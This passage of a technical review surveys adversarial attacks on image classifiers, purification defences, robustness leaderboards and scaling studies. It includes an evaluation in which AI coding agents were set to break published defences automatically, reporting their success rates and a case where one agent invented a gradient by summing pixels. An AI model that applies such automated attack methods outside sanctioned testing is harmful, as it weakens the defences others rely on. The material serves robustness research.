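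Purification defences need this treatment most. Those that use diffusion models combine randomness with a long computation, so early evaluations often relied on approximate gradients and too few random runs. Kassis and others showed in 2025, according to Talluri, that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim defeated one diffusion defence and proposed a better one, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the first.

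Räber and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake when testing defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classification. They used the compressor's own gradients, and also tried replacing them with those of a function that returns its input unchanged or of a second network that imitates the compressor. They also tried making the reconstruction as different as possible from the input. On ImageNet at 8/255, a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression kept 0.24 per cent accuracy.

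Compressors that produce realistic images, for example by inventing plausible leaf texture where compression had removed the original, did better. Two had an adjustable level of realism, and raising it increased accuracy at 8/255 from 12.2 to 21.1 per cent for one and from 8.6 to 21.2 per cent for the other. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the improvement. The first compressor's results at other budgets give this some support, because its accuracy fell steadily from 39.0 per cent at 4/255 to 6.4 per cent at 16/255, as one would expect if the attack's gradients were useful.

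The evidence for genuine robustness is still weak. The attacks normally used only ten PGD steps, and the first compressor was tested against just one type of attack. The accuracies also don't show whether invented detail makes a model harder to fool or only makes a damaging perturbation harder to find. The 21 per cent is an upper bound that a longer or better-adapted attack may lower.

Adapting an attack used to require an expert for each defence. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this unaided. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. It had to run the defence, make it differentiable, carry out an FGSM attack, and then extend that to PGD.

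In March 2025, the best agent on real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running correctly, made 22 differentiable and carried out a useful FGSM attack on 13, so most failures happened before the attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it made up a gradient by adding up the input pixels.

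Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 6 of the 51 real ones, which suggests that untidy code protected many defences better than their design did. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. An agent's failure, like any other failed attack, doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Its successes also call for some caution, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may not have run every defence with its best settings.

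### Current robust accuracy and its limits

The highest AutoAttack accuracies that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists from RobustBench are 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255. Both models use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and others. The list dates from July 2026, but its newest models are from 2024.

The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too high. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked another model first with 73.71 per cent, which implies that it lists the MeanSparse model at no more than that. The leaderboard replaces AutoAttack's figure with a lower one if a stronger attack finds it. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, so small changes in them disappear and the gradient through them is zero. An attack that approximates this step should therefore be stronger than AutoAttack. The ImageNet figure may also be too high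 for the same reason.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse model classifies 93.6 per cent of them correctly, while the best standard model reaches 99.5 per cent. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8 and 91.0 per cent. Part of the gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with standard ones of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points, about half the average gap to the best standard model.

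Larger models and more training data should raise robust accuracy further. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite evidence that larger models do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet. They tested models themselves with visible changes, such as geometric masks, instead of gradient attacks. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by about 13 points, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3.

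Zimmerli and colleagues describe a study of wide residual networks trained on large sets of synthetic images. Robust accuracy against gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the model and the dataset, but the trend levelled off near 90 per cent, about 16 points above the leading model. Better synthetic images made training more efficient, while poor ones limited the benefit of scale.

Part of the last 10 per cent may be impossible to gain, because some of the attacked images also fooled people. The benchmark scores each attacked image against its original label, but a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter the true label of a blurred image of 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier that gives the same answer as a person would then be marked wrong.
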